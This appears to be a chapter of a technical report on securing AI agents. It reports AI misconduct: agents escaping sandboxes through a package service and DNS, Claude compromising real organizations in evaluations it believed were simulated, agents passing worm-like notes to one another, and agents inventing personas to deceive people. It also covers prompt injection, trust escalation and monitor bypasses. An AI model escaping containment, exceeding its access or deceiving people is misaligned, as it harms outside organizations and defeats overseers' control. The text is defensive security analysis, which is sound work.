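The flaw also affects agents that call tools by name. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call could rely on information that had changed since an earlier one. Fusing pairs of calls into single operations reduced the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. But with all the paper's defences together, the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%. The automatic detector, which judged calls from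 the tools' descriptions alone, found just 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.

At the help desk, the gateway might confirm that ticket 481 belongs to customer A just before a staff member reassigns it to customer B. Agent A's note would then go to customer B. The surest fix is to have the database check the owner and add the note in one indivisible operation. The gateway can't do this alone, because other programs can change the database between the gateway's check and its write.

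Human approval leaves a longer gap before the action is executed. For example, a malicious page may change a payment's recipient after the user approves it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) addresses this with execution binding, which records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser.

Execution binding detects a changed request, but the circumstances that made the request reasonable may also have changed. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a broker for cloud systems that checks both. Suppose an agent has approval to open a firewall port for part of a network. The broker first checks that the request matches the approval, that nobody has revoked the approval, and that this part of the network still exists. If all three checks pass, it creates a short-lived credential for that one change. Each approval works once.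 If the broker crashes when it may already have made the change, the agent has to seek approval again.

The guarantee described by He and Yu holds only if the cloud service refuses changes from any identity outside the broker's control. Otherwise, an agent with an old administrator key could bypass all the broker's checks. The broker's information about the live system can also be slightly out of date, so its last check reduces the risk of acting on outdated information but doesn't always eliminate it.

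*Kairos* uses the time before an action becomes final to gather more evidence. Suppose a coding agent, following an outside guide, tries to install a hook that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. The monitor can't tell whether the hook is part of an ordinary setup, so it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see and lets the agent continue. If the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transmission, and a reviewer, by default another language model, can discard the hook.

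On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A stricter version refused everything that its written policy couldn't approve. It was no better at stopping attacks, within the normal variation between runs, and the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

Kairos can delay a file change, or a request whose reply the agent doesn't need yet. But if the agent needs the reply to continue, the monitor must decide before it sends the request, using only the evidence it has by then. The reviewing model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker may use that text to make it release a harmful action.

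## Chains of sub-agents and layers of sandboxes

A request may pass through several agents and services before it has any effect. At the help desk, a staff member asks agent A a question, agent A starts a sub-agent for part of the task, the sub-agent calls a gateway, and the gateway queries the ticket database. Any party in this chain might use more authority than the task needs or pass on a hostile instruction. An agent can also run inside several barriers at once, such as a container inside a virtual machine. Extra barriers help only if an agent that gets through one still has to defeat the next.

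### Whose rights apply at the end of the chain

Suppose the staff member is allowed to read customer A's 40 tickets. She asks why the customer disputed an invoice, and agent A gives the job to a sub-agent that is allowed to read only ticket 481. The sub-agent's request reaches the database through a gateway whose service account can read and change all 10,000 tickets.

The help desk can choose between two rules. Under the intersection rule, the request carries only those rights that every party has:

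$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{user}} \cap R_{\text{sub-agent}} \cap R_{\text{service}}$$

In this case, that leaves the right to read ticket 481. Under the other rule, the database checks only the service account's rights, so the same request carries permission to change 10,000 tickets.

| Request from the sub-agent | Intersection of all rights | Service account's own rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 481 | Allowed | Allowed |
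| Read another of customer A's tickets | Refused | Allowed |
| Read one of customer B's tickets | Refused | Allowed |
| Change ticket 481 | Refused | Allowed |

Adding a party to an intersection can remove rights but never add any. If the sub-agent started another sub-agent, the new one could read at most ticket 481. Under the other rule, every limit depends on the gateway, which becomes a confused deputy if it misses a check.

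The intersection rule needs an exception for a service's own work. For example, the gateway has to log each request, although no member of staff is allowed to write to the log. The gateway should use its own authority for the log entry and the intersection for the ticket.

The rule also can't enforce a limit that is missing from everyone's permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. If every party in a chain had permissions like these, their intersection would have the same gap. CoSAI therefore wants each action tied to a principal, an action, a resource and a condition, and it requires delegated authority to narrow at every step.

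### Credentials that holders can only narrow

The last service can apply the intersection rule only if it receives the limits set earlier in the chain. A credential can carry those limits. *Macaroons* (2014) describes a credential whose holders can each add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove any. At the help desk, it would work as follows.

1. The database creates a macaroon for the member of staff with the caveat "read customer A's tickets only", and agent A receives it.
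2. Agent A adds the caveats "ticket 481 only" and "before 10:15", and gives this narrower copy to the sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent sends the copy with its request.
4. The database checks the macaroon's signature and confirms that the request satisfies every caveat.

The signature is a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the right key. The database computes the first signature from its secret key *K* and the macaroon's identifier. Each new caveat *c* then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

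$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad \sigma_j = \mathrm{MAC}(\sigma_{j-1}, c_j)$$

A holder receives only the latest signature, which is enough to add a caveat, so agent A can narrow the macaroon without contacting the database. The sub-agent can't remove the last caveat because it would need the previous signature, which it can't compute from the one it has. The database has *K*, so it can recompute the whole series and detect any change.

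The added caveats limit only the narrow copy. Agent A still has the wider macaroon, so an attacker who takes over agent A with an injected instruction can reach all 40 tickets. A thief who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can read ticket 481 until 10:15, unless another caveat ties the macaroon to a particular connection or program. The caveats also don't show who added them, since anyone with the earlier copy could have added the same ones.

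### Recording who acts for whom

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) can record the user and each agent in the chain. An agent sends the authorization server one token representing the user and another representing itself, and receives a new token for the next service. The new token can name the user in its `sub` field and the agent acting for her in its `act` field. When that agent delegates to another, the next token's `act` field can name the new agent, with the earlier one nested inside it. The token sent to the database would then identify the member of staff as the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and agent A as the previous one.

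Under the standard, however, services are to base access decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the help desk could not rely on this record to refuse any request that had passed through a web-browsing agent. Recording a chain also doesn't narrow anyone's rights. To do that, the authorization server has to issue a token with fewer permissions at each exchange.

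The record may also be wrong, because RFC 8693 doesn't require the authorization server to check that the user's token and the agent's token belong to the same task. A correctly signed token could therefore combine one user's permission with the identity of an agent that was working for someone else. An optional field can restrict which agents may act for a user, but it doesn't prove that a particular agent was working on that user's request.

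| | Macaroon | Token exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Any holder | The authorization server |
| Contact needed to delegate | None | One exchange for each step |
| Can a later party get wider rights? | Not from the macaroon it received | Depends on the server's policy |
| Record of the parties | None by default | User and current actor, with earlier actors for information |

Several 2026 Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, propose ways to improve the record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve a chain of actors and check it at each exchange. As its April version explains, RFC 8693 leaves this undefined. Depending on the option, the whole chain is disclosed, part of it, or only the current actor. With full disclosure,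 the help desk could investigate a bad request more easily, but every service would also learn which other companies' agents had taken part.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic inconsistency. Existing standards have no common way to represent an agent acting for a user across token formats, or to state what kind of entity the actor is. With such a profile, a database could treat an AI agent differently from an ordinary program. Neither proposal removes the need to choose narrow permissions, because a verified chain could show exactly how a request reached the database and still end in a token that allows changes to 10,000 tickets.

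Agents can also send requests to agents that another company runs, using a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that A2A and MCP mainly cover authentication, network transport and authorization, and do less to address agents that blindly follow instructions. Authentication can show that a message came from a supplier's agent, but not whether the agent wrote it because of its user's request or because of something it read on a web page.

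There is also no agreement on whose identity an agent should have. Cowork gives its virtual machine a single-session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. But Anthropic leaves open whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users', and suggests the answer may be a mixture. An agent that acts as its user is simple to authorize, but its actions are hard to tell apart from the user's in a log. A separate identity makes the two distinguishable, but somebody then has to decide what the agent may do.

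### Sub-agents as a shield

A chain can also protect an agent from hostile text. Suppose agent A needs the total from an invoice that may contain an injected instruction. Agent A can start a sub-agent that reads the invoice, has no other tools, and returns only a number, so agent A never sees the instruction. CaMeL's quarantined model works on the same principle, except that the planning model doesn't see the number either.

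The shield's strength depends on what the sub-agent may return.

| Returned value | Possible values | What a hostile invoice can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the invoice is overdue | 2 | The answer |
| Which of customer A's 40 tickets it concerns | 40 | The choice of ticket |
| A total from $0 to $9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | The amount |
| A free-text summary | Practically unlimited | Whatever text can persuade agent A to do |

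A restricted format keeps out new instructions but not false answers. If agent A pays whatever total it receives, a hostile invoice can still cause a wrong payment. Ordinary code could compare the total with the purchase order before agent A pays.

The design by Zhang and colleagues places a disposable sub-agent between a firewall and a filter. In their example, a compromised flight-search tool returns a note with an instruction to authorize a $500 payment. The firewall converts outside content into a fixed format suited to the task before the sub-agent handles it, and the filter checks the sub-agent's answer before the long-lived agent receives it. The sub-agent ends with the task, so an instruction that takes it over can't remain in its context for the next task. But the filter follows policies written as prompts, and hostile text that gets through the firewall might mislead the filter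 too.

The shield fails when agent A trusts the summary more than the document it came from, which Anthropic calls trust escalation. Suppose the help desk's software treats web pages as untrusted and blocks any email prompted by one, but trusts messages from its own sub-agents. A sub-agent reads a page that falsely claims the supplier has a new bank account, and repeats the claim in its summary. Because the claim now arrives in a trusted message, agent A may email the accounts department to change the payment details. The software would have blocked that email if agent A had read the page directly.

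The remedy is to label a sub-agent's answer with the trust level of its least trusted source, as FIDES does when it combines data. Summarising a hostile page doesn't make its content more reliable, even if the model writing the summary is trustworthy. Untrusted text also needs to keep its untrusted label when agent A passes it to a sub-agent.

Jing and colleagues say the failure begins at the boundary between agents, when one agent accepts another's message as trusted reasoning by default. They cite *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 study in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. Longer chains make such a failure harder to trace, because agents summarize, forward and store each other's messages. By the time agent A acts, the original sentence may no longer be in its context. Jing and colleagues point to research on identifying which agent, message and step caused a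 failure. The help desk could make this easier by requiring every summary to cite its source document.

### When a second barrier helps

Barriers around an agent can be nested too. NVIDIA recommends virtualization to keep a sandbox's kernel separate from the host's. If the agent's commands also run under file and network rules inside the virtual machine, a flaw in those rules gives the agent access to the rest of the virtual machine but not to the host.

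The second barrier adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose, for example, that each barrier fails in 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks.

Now suppose that a common cause defeats both barriers in 2% of attacks, while each still fails in 5% of attacks overall. Let *r* be the probability that a given barrier fails when the common cause is absent, and suppose that those remaining failures are independent. Then

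$$0.02 + 0.98r = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.0306$$

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.02 + 0.98r^2 \approx 0.021$$

Both barriers now fail in about 2.1% of attacks, more than eight times the rate if their failures were independent. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
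| Two | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

Reducing the common cause from 2% to 0.2% would lower the two-barrier figure to about 0.43%. An operator should therefore look for what the existing barriers share before adding another.

The most obvious thing barriers can share is a kernel. Two nested containers can depend on the same kernel, and four of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms depend on the guest's kernel. Barriers can also share an administrator's password, a folder mounted through all of them, or a permitted service, like the package service that gave OpenAI's agents a way around their network limits.

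A mistaken belief can also be a common cause. Willison (2026) reports that after the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real organizations. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. That one error removed the network barrier and gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, which undermined any restraint it might otherwise have shown.

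### Repeated attempts and layers that don't overlap

A failure rate for a single attempt can also be misleading, because agents and attackers can try again. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts that adapted to its responses, the success rate was 5% to 6%.

An agent needs fewer attempts to get through nested barriers if it can keep its progress. Suppose, again for illustration, that each attempt on a barrier has an independent 5% chance of success. An agent that must get through two barriers in one attempt will need 400 attempts on average. If it can stay between the barriers after defeating the inner one, it will need an average of 20 for each, or 40 in total. An operator can take this progress away by detecting the first breach or by regularly replacing the whole environment. NVIDIA recommends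 managing a sandbox's lifetime for another reason, to stop code and secrets from accumulating there, and frequent replacement would serve both purposes.

Multiplying failure rates also makes sense only if an attack has to pass both barriers. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme published in March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers:

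- separation of the code from the host
- limits on computing resources
- access to files
- access to the network
- credentials
- rules about actions
- logging

The scheme scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the code inside can ignore the restriction, while 3 means the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it applies.

Most of these layers block different routes, so a high score in one can't make up for a low score in another. A container inside a virtual machine gives two barriers against an escape to the host, but the help desk may still have only one against a data leak.

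Even overlapping barriers can fail one after another, because attackers search for weaknesses in them. Willison describes how the company Parameter Labs got past two protections in ChatGPT. Interactive HTML previews ran in a sandboxed frame, and a security policy restricted which scripts the surrounding page could load. But a component of that page accepted messages from the frame, and the policy trusted a domain that could return an attacker's code. A malicious shared link could have exposed private data from any signed-in user who opened it. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

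Layers can also interfere with each other. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's automatic approval mode that he says worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, the approval classifier allowed the malicious program to start, then blocked Claude's command to stop it when Claude detected it.

Some environments can't nest virtual machines. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a new sandbox from within the web version of Claude Code, which ran in a microVM that couldn't host another one. Claude ran the tests on GitHub's servers instead. This was useful and involved no attack, but the code ran outside the microVM that confined the agent. An operator who adds a barrier around an agent also has to consider which other computers the agent can use to run code.

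### The dispute over very capable agents

Brooker (2026) argues for sandboxing on the grounds that generating text has no outside effects in itself and an agent acts only through tools. He would put the agent in a box, an exact, deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Training and careful prompts help, but only by making the model less likely to request a harmful action, while the box's rules apply whatever the model requests.

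Many security specialists also see the incidents of 2026 as failures to build adequate sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 with suitable software could have made the same kind of escape. He thinks it surprised only people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Coder's chief executive likewise argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, though his company has a commercial interest in this area. These arguments show that the incidents are weak evidence against good sandboxes, but not that a good sandbox would hold against the strongest current models.

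*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester, and even a harmless-looking feature such as a display gave the agent more to attack. Marchand and colleagues had tested escapes only from containers, so this result is a serious warning for anyone who relies on a virtual machine alone. It doesn't settle how well a microVM with very few devices would do, but it gives operators a reason to remove every device an agent doesn't need.

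In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens also calls for stronger sandboxes. His research group has published designs for hardware and software that would make escapes harder. He says existing sandboxes are hard to judge because companies have reasons to keep the details private, and outsiders can't find faults in a design they can't examine.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) assesses the arguments that others have made. He recounts mistakes that support the specialists' view. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left unpatched a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But he also describes an incident from late September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. An agent used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach an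 outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused further training runs of that model. Programs routinely need DNS, so operators can easily overlook it as a route for data.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green also compares the notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other to the two halves of a computer worm: text that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the text to the next one. Personal agents such as Muse run separately, but they can all read email and shared documents. A worm could spread through those without escaping any sandbox, because the agents are meant to read and send messages. Green notes that OpenAI has demonstrated self-replicating injections, but that nobody has yet seen one spreading in the wild.

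To stop such a worm, an operator would have to control what agents may do after reading untrusted messages, because stronger isolation would not stop it. CaMeL and FIDES apply this kind of control, but agents complete fewer tasks under it. Similarly, a sandbox can control whether the gym-booking agent reaches the booking service, but the service has to check whose reservation the agent may change.

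In theory, an operator could strengthen a sandbox by running a powerful AI entirely under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer process data without decrypting them. *FHE can't save us* argues that this would take too much computation to be feasible, even after plausible advances in hardware. The essay also mentions the view that a sandboxed AI would most likely get out by persuading people. Some evidence suggests that agents already try to deceive people when they have the means. According to Harvard Gazette, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had invented online personas during security tests to gain improper access to real people and companies. Encryption would not prevent such deception if somebody decrypted the AI's messages and acted on them.

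AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* falls between the two camps. It accepts that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but rejects the idea that decades-old security practice is all companies need. It argues that controls will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in them, and that further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. It also admits that its authors had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

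That admission matters for how much harm a failed sandbox would do. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Shapira debates the security entrepreneur Zack Korman, who expects failures to fall short of extinction and to give people a chance to respond. Shapira doubts that anybody at the AI companies is in a position to press a stop button. OpenAI's record gives his doubt some support. According to Green, one of its teams saw an agent posting to the message board in late May, more than a month before the company acted.
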